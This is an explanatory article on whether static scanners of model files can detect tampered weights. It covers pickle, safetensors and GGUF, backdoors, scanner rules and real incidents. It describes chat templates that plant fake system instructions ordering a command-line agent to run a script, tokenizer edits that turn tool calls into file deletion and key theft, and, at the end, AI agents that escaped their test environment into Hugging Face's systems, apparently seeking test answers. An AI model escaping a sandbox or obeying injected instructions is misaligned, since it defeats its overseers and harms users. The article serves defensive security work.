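# Can static scanners of model files detect tampered weights?

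## Model files, weights and what counts as tampering

A model scanner is a program that inspects a trained machine-learning model's file before anyone uses the model. Companies and individuals share many such files through public hubs, which are websites where anyone can upload or download models. The best known is Hugging Face. Most scanners search a file for code that would run on the user's machine when the file is opened. But a model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers produced by training, and someone can change that behaviour by altering the weights without adding any code. Whether a scanner can detect such a change just by reading the file is a separate and harder question.

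### What a model file holds

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of multiplication and addition, using numbers called weights. The model file groups these weights into tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a name and a shape. *Serialization semantics* (2026), a page in the manual for the widely used neural-network framework PyTorch, gives the example of a toy network with two layers and four tensors. The tensor `l0.weight` has two rows of four numbers and begins 0.1400, 0.4563, −0.0271, −0.4406. The other three tensors hold two numbers, two numbers and one, for a total of thirteen weights. A large language model has billions of weights of the same kind. Nothing about 0.1400 shows that it is the right value, since another training run would have produced a different number and an equally well-formed file.

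Running a model requires a program that applies the model's weights in the right order. Some formats store that program with the weights. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) says that TensorFlow's SavedModel keeps the complete TensorFlow program in the same directory as the weights. Other formats only name the architecture, such as `llama`, and the user's software supplies the program.

A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces (tokens), and a chat model needs a chat template, which turns a list of messages into one long sequence with control markers between the speakers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and that two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, expect different markers and would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The template is a small program in Jinja, a templating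 language with Python-like syntax. The Transformers library saves it as a separate text file beside the tokenizer, according to Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, and anyone can edit it. An edited template can therefore change a model's answers without changing any weights. This is tampering with the model in a broad sense, but examining the weights can't detect it.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

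*DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning model files, divides their formats into two types. Code-based formats, such as pickle, hold instructions for rebuilding objects. Data-based formats, such as safetensors and GGUF, restrict the content to a fixed schema.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of writing objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the objects, and because those instructions can call functions, a malicious file can run any code its author chooses. The manual page for Python's *pickle* module includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." People still use pickle, and *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a count in which monthly downloads of pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

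Since version 1.6, PyTorch has by default written a ZIP archive in which the entry `data.pkl` holds the pickle instructions and the folder `data/` holds the numbers, with one entry for each block of tensor storage. A scanner can therefore read all of `data.pkl` without opening the folder that contains the weights. Tensors from certain devices are an exception, because their numbers go into the pickle itself. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function also refuses by default to call any function outside an approved list, but this restriction applies only to code, so changing the numbers in a file doesn't affect whether it passes.

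Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle, and its *Crate safetensors* describes the whole format in a few lines. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end position. Everything after the header is raw numbers. For example, a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256 has 4,096 weights and takes up 8,192 bytes. The header may also hold free-form notes as pairs of text strings, but the format has no place for a function call. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw leading to code execution. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many leading open models now come in this format by default.

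The safetensors format only makes model files safe to load. Its library checks that the positions in the header cover the data without gaps or overlaps, but according to Hugging Face it does not check the tensor values, which may include infinities and "not a number" entries.

GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers with ggml, a lightweight library written in C and C++. Under its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a single file contains everything needed to load the model: metadata, a table of tensors, then the tensor data. The metadata can include the tokenizer and the chat template, so a GGUF file may carry a Jinja program even though it has no pickle instructions. Other metadata fields describe the model's source and its parent models, with names, authors and web addresses. These are claims about origin made by whoever writes the file, and nothing in the format links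 them to the tensor data.

### How weights come to change

The most common way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. To make a chat model, developers usually train a base model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on conversations. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output, and a full fine-tune can change nearly every number in the file.

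An adapter is a small file of weight changes that the user's software adds to a base model. Most adapters follow a method with the name LoRA, for low-rank adaptation, which rests on a saving in arithmetic. Let *W* be one of the model's weight matrices, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of storing a change for each of them, LoRA stores a tall matrix *B* with 8 columns and a wide matrix *A* with 8 rows, and the model then uses

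*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

The two small matrices together hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original count, yet their product can alter every entry of *W*. The trainer chooses the rank, which is 8 here. The user may keep the adapter as a separate file, and ggml reserves a file type for this. Or someone may add *BA* to *W* once and save the result, *W′*, as an ordinary model. The change is then no longer stored separately, and only a person who has *W* can recover *BA*, by subtracting *W* from *W′*.

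A person can also change a weight without training the model. A safetensors header gives the exact position of every tensor, and PyTorch documents a way to list tensor positions in its own files for "direct checkpoint manipulation" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). With these positions, a person can overwrite a number without changing the file's length, tensor names or shapes. By default, PyTorch stores a checksum with each entry, which guards against accidental changes, but anyone who edits an entry can recompute its checksum.

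Quantization, or conversion to lower precision, changes weights for a legitimate reason, which is to save memory. If a converter rounds to the nearest tenth, the four weights quoted above, 0.1400, 0.4563, −0.0271 and −0.4406, become 0.1, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.4. Real schemes use a separate scale for each small block of weights, but they also lose information. The GGUF specification therefore calls only for tensor data that is "close or identical" to the original. Software can expand the numbers back to full precision for further training, as Hugging Face's *GGUF* explains, but 0.1 does not turn back into 0.1400. Because an honest conversion changes almost every weight, a changed weight is hard to treat as a warning sign.

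### Weight tampering

Weight tampering is a change to a model's weights made without authorisation from the publisher the user relies on. The American standards institute NIST defines tampering in general more narrowly, requiring the act to be intentional as well as unauthorised. The definition here omits intent because a careless upload and a malicious one may contain identical bytes, so someone who has only the file cannot always tell them apart.

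Under this definition, whether a file counts as tampered depends on its publisher and its user as well as its contents. A fine-tune of a well-known model is an ordinary release if it is published under the name of the person who made it, and users who download it rely on that person. The same file is tampered if it is published under the original publisher's name, even though the weights are identical. The same reasoning applies to a third party's quantized copy, since a user who knowingly downloads it relies on the converter as well as the original developer.

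### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can create one by corrupting the training so that the model responds to the trigger with a behaviour the attacker chose, which NIST calls a *backdoor poisoning attack*. An attacker can also create one by editing the weights directly.

An attacker could take a spam filter that catches 98% of spam and fine-tune it on extra examples in which every spam message containing the phrase "blue heron" is labelled "not spam". The filter would still catch 98% of spam in ordinary mail, so its owner's usual tests would show nothing wrong. If the attacker then sent 200 spam messages containing the phrase and 190 got through, the attack success rate would be 95%. This rate is the share of inputs with the trigger, here the phrase, on which the hidden behaviour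 appears. It should be measured only on spam, because the filter would let legitimate messages containing the phrase through anyway.

### Three questions in one word

When a vendor or a hub reports that it has "scanned" a model, the word may refer to any of these questions:

1. Will loading this file run code?
2. Are these the weights the publisher released?
3. Do these weights contain hidden harmful behaviour?

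The answers vary independently, as some versions of the spam filter show.

| Version of the file | Runs code on loading? | Publisher's weights? | Hidden harmful behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safetensors file from an honest publisher, unaltered | No | Yes | No |
| Pickle file with the same weights, plus an instruction that steals passwords | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safetensors file whose publisher trained in the "blue heron" trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
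| Safetensors file that a stranger fine-tuned to handle Dutch mail better and re-uploaded under the publisher's name | No | No | No |
| Safetensors file that a stranger fine-tuned to add the trigger and re-uploaded under the publisher's name | No | No | Yes |

People easily confuse the second and third questions because the attacker they have in mind is usually the stranger in the last row. In the third row, the publisher put the backdoor there and the user received exactly what the publisher released, so the weights are harmful but would pass a perfect integrity check. A digest (a short fingerprint of the file) or a cryptographic signature can help with the second question, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe. The Dutch filter is the opposite case. Someone tampered with it, so a check against the original should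 raise an alarm, but a perfect backdoor detector would not, because the filter does nothing malicious.

Code that runs when a model file is loaded can overwrite the weights in memory, so a file whose stored weights are intact may still produce an altered model. Even a file that runs no code can contain any weights, including tampered ones.

### Static tests and how to score them

A test is static if it reads the file without running the suspect model on any input. Listing pickle instructions, computing the average of a tensor and subtracting one set of weights from another are all static. So is feeding the suspect's weights to a second model trained to recognise bad ones, since the suspect itself never runs. Sending the spam filter a message about herons is not static, because the filter has to run to process it.

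Detectors of bad weights usually give each model a suspicion score, and the examiner picks a threshold above which a model is flagged. Suppose a detector gives five clean models the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and four backdoored models the scores 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.50, the detector catches three of the four backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces that rate to zero, but the detector then catches only two backdoored models. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 catches all four but raises the false-positive rate to 40%.

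The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Four bad models and five clean ones make 20 pairs. The bad model at 0.35 outscores three clean ones, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the other two outscore all five, so the AUC is (3 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 20 = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

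An AUC of 0.85 does not account for how rare bad models are. On a hub with 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, the same detector with its threshold at 0.50 would catch seven or eight of the ten. It would also flag about 2,000 of the 9,990 clean models, and somebody would have to look into every one of them.

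## What load-time scanners read and what their verdict covers

Most model scanners are load-time scanners, designed to check whether loading a file runs code. Some developers also claim on their product pages that their scanners find backdoors or tampering, or inspect weights. The documented rules behind most of these claims test something other than the weights.

### How a pickle file calls a function

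Many of the rules concern pickle, the format whose files are lists of instructions for Python. These instructions, called opcodes, work on a stack, which is a pile of values that grows and shrinks at the top. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 opcodes. Most of them put a value such as a string on the stack, or combine values that are already there. `GLOBAL` imports a named function or class from a Python module and puts it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Six opcodes are enough to print a word:

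| Opcode | What Python does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `GLOBAL builtins print` | Imports the function `print` | `print` |
| `MARK` | Marks a position | `print`, mark |
| `UNICODE hello` | Adds a string | `print`, mark, "hello" |
| `TUPLE` | Packs everything above the mark into one group of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `print("hello")` and adds the result, which is empty | `None` |
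| `STOP` | Ends and returns the top value | |

An attacker can replace `print` with `exec`, a built-in function that runs any text as Python code. Hugging Face demonstrates this with a file that prints a taunting message and then returns the original data the user expected.

Scanners can't reject every file that uses `REDUCE`, because ordinary PyTorch files need it too. To rebuild a tensor, the pickle imports the PyTorch function `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and calls it with arguments that include the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers in the archive. PyTorch usually stores the numbers themselves outside the pickle, in the `data/` folder. Two models with the same architecture but completely different weights can therefore have identical pickle instructions.

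### From a list of imports to a verdict

A scanner needs to list the opcodes without executing them, which Python's `pickletools` module can do. The scanner first finds the pickle data, unpacking a ZIP archive if necessary, and then collects the module and name of every import. The `GLOBAL` opcode includes both, but the newer `STACK_GLOBAL` takes them from the stack, so the scanner has to determine which strings earlier opcodes put there. Finally, it checks each import against either a denylist, which blocks only the listed imports, or an allowlist, which permits only the listed imports.

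Scanners differ in which parts of a file they examine:

| Scanner | What it examines | Does it evaluate tensor values? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picklescan (open source) | Imports in pickle data | No |
| ModelScan (Protect AI, open source) | Imports in pickle data; unsafe layers and operators in some other formats | No |
| Fickling (Trail of Bits, open source) | Imports and calls in pickle data | No |
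| ClamAV (general antivirus) | The file's bytes, for signs of known malware | No |
| Guardian, now in Prisma AIRS (commercial) | Code, operators, the model's graph, metadata | No documented rule does |
| ModelAudit (Promptfoo, open source) | Code, file structure and metadata in over 42 formats | In some formats, but by default not for large language models |
| SafePickle (research) | How often each opcode occurs in pickle data | No |

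Evaluating a tensor value means treating its bytes as a number. An antivirus program may only compare the same bytes with known malware. ModelAudit similarly searches raw PyTorch tensor files for the byte patterns that begin Windows, Linux and macOS programs. Such searches can find a program hidden among the weights, but they can't determine whether a weight is wrong.

Hugging Face runs the same kind of import check as Picklescan on every pickle file users upload, and shows the imports beside the file. It maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis. It also runs ClamAV, but warns users that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits. Chhabria's *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* compares results on the Hub from these two tools, ModelScan, the security company JFrog and VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines. Its March 2026 comparison of file formats shows that Picklescan,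 Fickling and ModelScan have no rules for safetensors or GGUF, so the lack of a warning from them about such a file means only that they have none to apply.

A denylist misses any dangerous function that its maintainers haven't thought of, and Python libraries contain far too many functions to list. The security company Trail of Bits therefore added an allowlist to its tool Fickling in September 2025. According to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the developers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few imports. They allowed an import only if it could not run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another round of unpickling. Fickling can apply the allowlist while a file loads, stopping with an error at the first import that isn't on the list.

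In the company's benchmark, Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones. The developers made the malicious files by injecting payloads into clean ones, so the 100% applies to kinds of attack they already knew about. Fickling's allowlist, like PyTorch's own list of approved functions, doesn't check the weights, because it has to let PyTorch rebuild tensors from any numbers.

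SafePickle doesn't use a list of names at all. Ohayon and colleagues describe a file by the share of each opcode,

*f*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of times opcode *i* occurs and *k* is the number of different opcodes. They trained classifiers on these shares. For example, Hugging Face's guide shows a pickle file that stores one sentence with five opcodes, each of which occurs once, so each has a share of 20%. Replacing the word "friend" with "stranger" leaves every share at 20%. The same is true when someone replaces one weight with another, and the classifier's score then stays exactly the same.

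Ohayon and colleagues also tested the other scanners on 648 clean and 79 malicious files they collected from Hugging Face. Their best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files in its test set and passed 96.9% of the clean ones. Picklescan caught 97.5% of the malicious files but passed none of the clean ones. On a second collection, from an earlier project called PickleBall, Picklescan caught 97.2% of the malicious files and passed 92.6% of the clean ones, so its zero on the first collection was probably due more to those files than to Picklescan. When the researchers trained their classifier on the first collection and tested it on the second, it did worse than Picklescan on both counts, catching 93.0% of the malicious files and passing 60.8% of the clean ones.

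Fickling caught 57.1% of malicious files in the first collection and 88.2% in the second, well below Trail of Bits' own figure. The two tests may not be comparable, because Ohayon and colleagues describe using Fickling's rule-based warnings and don't mention the allowlist. ModelScan flagged every clean file in both collections, perhaps because the researchers counted any reported issue as a detection. In all these tests, "malicious" meant containing malicious code, so none of the percentages measures how well a scanner detects altered weights.

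### "Backdoor Threats" in Guardian

Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, is now part of Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. Guardian's reports have three headings: "Deserialization Threats", "Backdoor Threats" and "Runtime Threats". *ScanMe / Models*, a Palo Alto Networks report on a scan from November 2024, has four entries under "Deserialization Threats", one under "Runtime Threats" and none under "Backdoor Threats". A reader could easily take the empty heading as evidence that the weights contain no backdoor.

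But the rule behind it tests the model's architecture. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules*, the "Model Architecture Backdoor Check" looks for a parallel path for data through the model. Some formats, including ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store a model as a graph of operations, with connections that carry data from one to the next. An attacker can add a second route from input to output that does nothing until a trigger appears. In the spam filter from the earlier example, an added branch could check for "blue heron" and override the normal answer without any change to the filter's learned weights.

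The attacker in the original example instead fine-tuned the filter, which changed its weights but not the graph, so there is no extra path for the rule to detect. JFrog's backdoor category is also limited to the graph, since JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes hidden layers, malicious graph structures and conditional paths.

Even for architectural backdoors, the check can't confirm or rule out an attack. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that existing defences, including static graph inspection, have trouble with triggers that are stealthy or spread across the model. According to Palo Alto Networks, a positive result means that the model has at least one non-standard path that someone should investigate. The company's *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records that the scanner marked an NVIDIA model as "Suspicious" under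 this rule in July 2026. That result identifies an unusual graph but doesn't establish that anyone attacked the model.

The advice that comes with the rules fits this narrower reading. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* suggests looking for the backdoor with Netron, a program that draws a model's graph. The company's page on SavedModel also recommends using signatures to verify that nobody has tampered with a model. For several kinds of finding, the company suggests converting the model to safetensors. This removes pickle instructions, but an ordinary conversion copies the weights as they are, including any that an attacker has changed.

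Palo Alto Networks says on a product page that its scanner inspects "architecture, weights, operators and embedded code", but none of the documented rules tests the values of the weights. The rules cover code that runs during loading or use, unknown operators, extra paths in the graph, file formats, storage locations, licences and the publisher's identity. The product may test weights in a way that the rules don't mention, but then customers have no description of the test and no error rates for it.

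### "Tampering" and weight statistics in ModelAudit

ModelAudit is the clearest exception among these tools, but not because of the checks its documentation links to "tampering". For TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones and other small devices, Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists "buffer validation to detect tampering". A buffer is a block of bytes that holds a tensor's data. To detect a changed number in it, the tool would need the original number or a digest of the original buffer. The documentation mentions neither, so the check is probably structural, such as testing whether each buffer has the right size. For ONNX, ModelAudit looks for "file size mismatches that could indicate tampering", but this check can't reveal an edit that leaves the file the same length. Its main safetensors scanner checks the header, metadata, number types, sizes and positions.

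A separate component, the Weight Distribution Scanner, does evaluate tensor values. It works on PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and safetensors files, and it concentrates on the final layers. For each output neuron, which is a unit that produces one of a layer's outputs, it measures the overall size *m* of the neuron's weights. It then calculates how unusual that size is. The standard formula is

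*z* = (*m* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the average size in the layer and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the sizes vary. By default the threshold is 3. If the sizes average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a neuron of size 2.4 has *z* = 4 and the scanner flags it. The scanner also looks for neurons whose weights form a different pattern from their neighbours' and for extreme individual weights. Promptfoo's reasoning is that a neuron that responds to a trigger typically has abnormal weights.

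The size test is limited in small layers because an extreme neuron also increases *σ*. No neuron in a layer of *n* neurons can have a *z* above √(*n* − 1), so the maximum in the output layer of a ten-class classifier is exactly 3. If ModelAudit uses the standard formula, its default setting, which flags only values above 3, can't flag any neuron in that layer, no matter how large an attacker makes the neuron's weights. The other two tests might still flag it.

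Promptfoo turns off its statistical weight checks by default for large language models because their weights naturally vary so much. It classes a model as a large language model if the output layer has more than 10,000 entries. GGUF isn't on the weight-checking component's list of formats.

Promptfoo's published validation doesn't test whether this component can find backdoors. Chhabria reports scans of more than 1,000 models in 14 formats, with no false positives in a final run on 100 models. That result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, and it doesn't measure detection. He also reports that ModelAudit found 16 issues in 11 test files where ModelScan found 3, but he doesn't say that any of the 16 involved altered weights.

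An earlier package page for ModelAudit said that the tool detects "model backdoors with hidden functionality or suspicious weight patterns", but the current page uses the softer phrase "potential backdoor indicators". According to ModelAudit's *Security Model and Limitations*, the tool is designed to catch unsafe deserialization, suspicious code and commands, archive abuse, and known malicious patterns or vulnerabilities. The list does not include altered weights.

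Weight statistics can also raise alarms about ordinary models. The small open-source scanner *assay*, from mlab-sh, has an optional weight inspection whose results its developers call "signals", "never verdicts". It measures each layer's distance from the median layer in median absolute deviations, a unit of spread that extreme values barely affect. In the developers' example run on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model with 12 layers, it flagged layer 3 at 6.0 units and layer 11 at 7.3, against a default threshold of 5. The developers use the same file as their known-good copy in other examples, so they regard both alarms as false. They explain that layers in a normally trained model differ from one another, and that someone with only that file can't tell a natural peak from an injected one.

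### Changing one value

A very small safetensors file shows why a structural check can't detect a changed weight. Suppose the file has one tensor, which holds only the number 1.0 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in large language models. Its header could be

`{"w":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[0,2]}}`

This is 55 characters long, and one space of padding brings it to 56 bytes. Adding the eight bytes for the header's length and the two bytes for the number itself makes the file 66 bytes long.

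A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The number 1.0 is 0 01111111 0000000, which is 3F80 in hexadecimal. Changing the last bit from 0 to 1 adds 1/128 and gives 3F81, or 1.0078125. The file's first 64 bytes and its length stay the same, as do the tensor's name, type, shape and position.

A scanner that examines only the header and the file's length must therefore return the same verdict before and after the edit. Even if an attacker replaced every number in a tensor of 16 million, the header could stay the same. Either edit would change the file's SHA-256 digest, but a user would need a trusted digest to detect the change.

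The changed byte could in principle alter the verdict of a scanner that reads the tensor bytes. ClamAV's verdict might change if the new byte completed or broke a malware pattern. ModelAudit's weight statistics would change slightly, but a 0.8% change to one weight in a large layer would rarely push a score over the threshold. Ohayon and colleagues looked up each file's MD5 digest, another kind of fingerprint, in VirusTotal's records of known files. This lookup recognises only files that somebody has already submitted. Because the digest depends on every byte, changing one weight in a known malicious file would make the lookup miss it.

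### What a clean result does to a suspicion

The same reasoning works for any scanner that ignores tensor values. Let *w* be the tensor values in a file and *s* everything else. The scanner's verdict *V* depends only on *s*, so for any other set of values *w′* of the same size,

*V*(*s*, *w*) = *V*(*s*, *w′*).

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has changed the weights and nothing else. The odds of an edit are then 1 to 99. Bayes' rule says how a clean result should affect them:

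new odds = old odds × P(clean result | edit) / P(clean result | no edit).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the edit didn't depend on the contents of *s*, a clean result is equally likely with or without the edit, so the ratio is 1. The odds of tampering stay at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A positive result doesn't change the odds either, because the scanner would also have flagged the unedited file.

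A person who alters weights may also add malicious code. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 files have tampered weights, and that 300 of those also contain added code that the scanner catches. The scanner also wrongly flags 2% of all the other files. It then passes 686 of the 700 files in which only the weights have changed, and 97,020 of the 99,000 untampered files. The share of tampered files drops from 1% before the scan to 0.7% (686 / 97,706) among the files that pass, but only because the scanner removed the 300 files with added code. Files in which only the weights have changed make up 0.7% both before and after the scan.

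With ModelAudit's weight statistics turned on, a clean result can change the probability that a model was tampered with. For example, if the statistics flagged 40% of tampered models and 5% of untampered ones, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, and would lower a 1% probability of tampering to about 0.6%. Promptfoo's documentation gives neither rate, so users can't do this calculation for the real tool.

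### Code that changes the weights during loading

Code that runs when a model file is loaded can itself alter the weights. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes one such technique, Sleepy Pickle, in which the attacker inserts extra instructions into a model's pickle file. When the user loads the file, these instructions run and can overwrite some of the weights in memory, for example to add a backdoor. They can also replace the model's Python functions, which lets the attacker change the model's inputs and outputs without touching the weights. ModelScan's README also lists "model poisoning" among the things that malicious code in a model file can do.

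A load-time scanner may catch such an attack by flagging the imports it needs, but scanners miss some malicious code. In 2025, Trail of Bits uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that could load a different model from the internet, and none of the Hub's scanners flagged it. Even when a scanner catches the code, it has not examined the altered weights, because they don't exist until the code runs.

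This overlap disappears if someone loads the file and saves the resulting model. Suppose a Sleepy Pickle attack overwrites part of a model in memory, and the user then exports that model to safetensors and shares it. The new file contains the altered weights but not the code that altered them, so a load-time scanner has no malicious code to detect.

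## What public hubs and real incidents have shown

Researchers and companies have reported malicious models on public hubs, but in nearly all of those cases the harmful part was outside the weights. These reports give some evidence about whether attackers publish files with altered weights and no malicious code.

### Malware and chat templates in GGUF files

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, published on the researcher's site Malspark, reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so fewer people may have been affected than the title suggests. The Hong Kong reporter 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, reports 2,807 downloads by 29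 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five models.

Two of the models came from an account named Mir2k, which put a Windows remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the victim's computer, after the model data in each GGUF file. A GGUF file's table of tensors gives each tensor's position, so the model data ends where the farthest tensor ends. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the header and table point to, and doesn't warn the user about any data after them. In the first file, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the second, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software recognises.

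A program in a part of the file that no software reads can't start by itself, so Mir2k used the chat template to get it started. On 26 November the attacker added a hidden instruction to both templates that told the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

The trojan had been there for almost two weeks by then. HeadTopics' summary of a Japanese press report, *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*, dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November and says that both files contained the malware from the start. 黃 describes the early files as clean, but Düzgün's account agrees with HeadTopics. Before 26 November, checking only the templates would have revealed nothing wrong, but checking for bytes after the last tensor could have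 caught both files.

The other three models, from an account named timdedid, had no hidden program. If a user's message contained a trigger phrase, their templates inserted a fake system instruction that ordered an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To the user this would look much like a backdoor, but the trigger was in the template, which anyone could copy into another model's file, and the attack required no change to the weights. Düzgün notes that Fogel and colleagues had already tested such attacks in the laboratory, on 18 models and four programs for running them.

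Safetensors would have prevented only part of this. Its loader rejects files with extra bytes after the tensors, but an attacker can edit a safetensors model's chat template just as easily.

Düzgün also released a tool, gguf-radar, which looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the model. It can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden bytes, but it copies the weights unchanged, including any that an attacker has altered. According to 黃, when the file is on a remote server, the tool reads only its beginning and end, so it never receives most of the tensor data. The full scan probably worked in a similar way, because reading every repository in full would have required downloading about 3.3 million gigabytes even if the average repository held only one gigabyte.

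Five models in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but that figure is not the rate of tampered weights, or even of malicious models. The scan covered only what was online on one day, so it couldn't count repositories that Hugging Face had already taken down. The findings also come from one researcher's own report, and the press accounts repeat them without testing them. Hugging Face removed the five repositories, which supports the verdict on those five but doesn't show how many others the scan missed.

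### Scripts, pickle code and empty repositories

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text so that users can remove it. Someone soon copied its description almost word for word into a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer identified the repository as malicious on 7 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

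The malicious code was in two scripts stored beside the model. The instructions told Windows users to run `start.bat` and everyone else to run `loader.py`. The Python script fetched a command from the internet, which started a chain of downloads ending in a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets (The Hacker News, 2026). The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", so they are not a reliable count of victims. It also found six more repositories with a similar loader, most named after well-known models.

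Neither account mentions any change to a model's weights. The attackers needed only a famous name and a user willing to run a script.

Some attackers don't use a model at all. In late November 2026, JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (hosted pages for demonstrating models) that led visitors to malware disguised as tools for the game Roblox. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the same attackers also made at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

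In an older case the harm was in pickle code. The security company ReversingLabs found two PyTorch models on Hugging Face that opened a connection through which an attacker could control the user's machine. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the attackers had deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. Picklescan reported an error at the break but didn't flag the dangerous functions, even though Python would run them before reaching it. Judging by screenshots of the deleted repositories, the two models had been online for more than eight months before anyone noticed, even though Hugging Face was scanning for malicious pickle code. Nobody was routinely scanning its models for altered weights, so there is little reason to expect that tampered weights would have been found sooner.

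### Edited tokenizer files

A tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens and turns the model's output tokens back into text. An attacker who edits the second step can change what the user or another program receives without changing what the model computes.

Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, demonstrated this for HiddenLayer on Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft. The demonstrations concern tool calls, which are structured instructions that a model writes for other software to carry out. Each attack replaced one piece of text in the file `tokenizer.json`:

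| Token number | Original text | Replacement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1684 | `://` | The same characters with the address of the attacker's server added | Web addresses that the model writes lead through that server |
| 3973 | `ls` (list the files) | `rm .env` (delete a settings file) | A request to list files deletes one |
| 60 | `]` (end of a tool call) | A second tool call, then `]` | Every tool call brings another one with it |

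In the second attack, the user asks for a list of files and the model correctly produces token 3973. The tokenizer then decodes the token as `rm .env` and passes that to the program that runs commands. In one version of the third attack, the extra tool call sent the machine's passwords and access keys to a server that stood in for the attacker's.

The method also works on ONNX and GGUF models. A GGUF file stores the vocabulary in its metadata, so an attacker can edit the vocabulary without changing any tensors. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so a model trained from a tampered copy will have the same fault. In a post on a similar weakness, NVIDIA points out that tokenizer files are plain text, which makes them far easier to read and edit than a binary model file.

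HiddenLayer demonstrated how an attacker could edit a tokenizer, but didn't report finding an edited one in use. According to ControlPlane's *tampered tokenizers an ai supply chain meltdown*, HiddenLayer said that no publicly available automated scanner could detect the attack at the time. A user could still detect it by comparing `tokenizer.json` with a trusted copy. Comparing only the weights would not reveal the attack, because it doesn't change them.

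### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

The attackers in these cases published files from their own accounts. Someone who broke into the hub could do worse by replacing the weights in another publisher's repository, so that users would download a tampered file from the correct address. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports that HiddenLayer found a possible route to this, a flaw in Hugging Face's tool for converting models to safetensors that an attacker could have used to hijack models.

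In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from their test environment got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, and they were apparently looking for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

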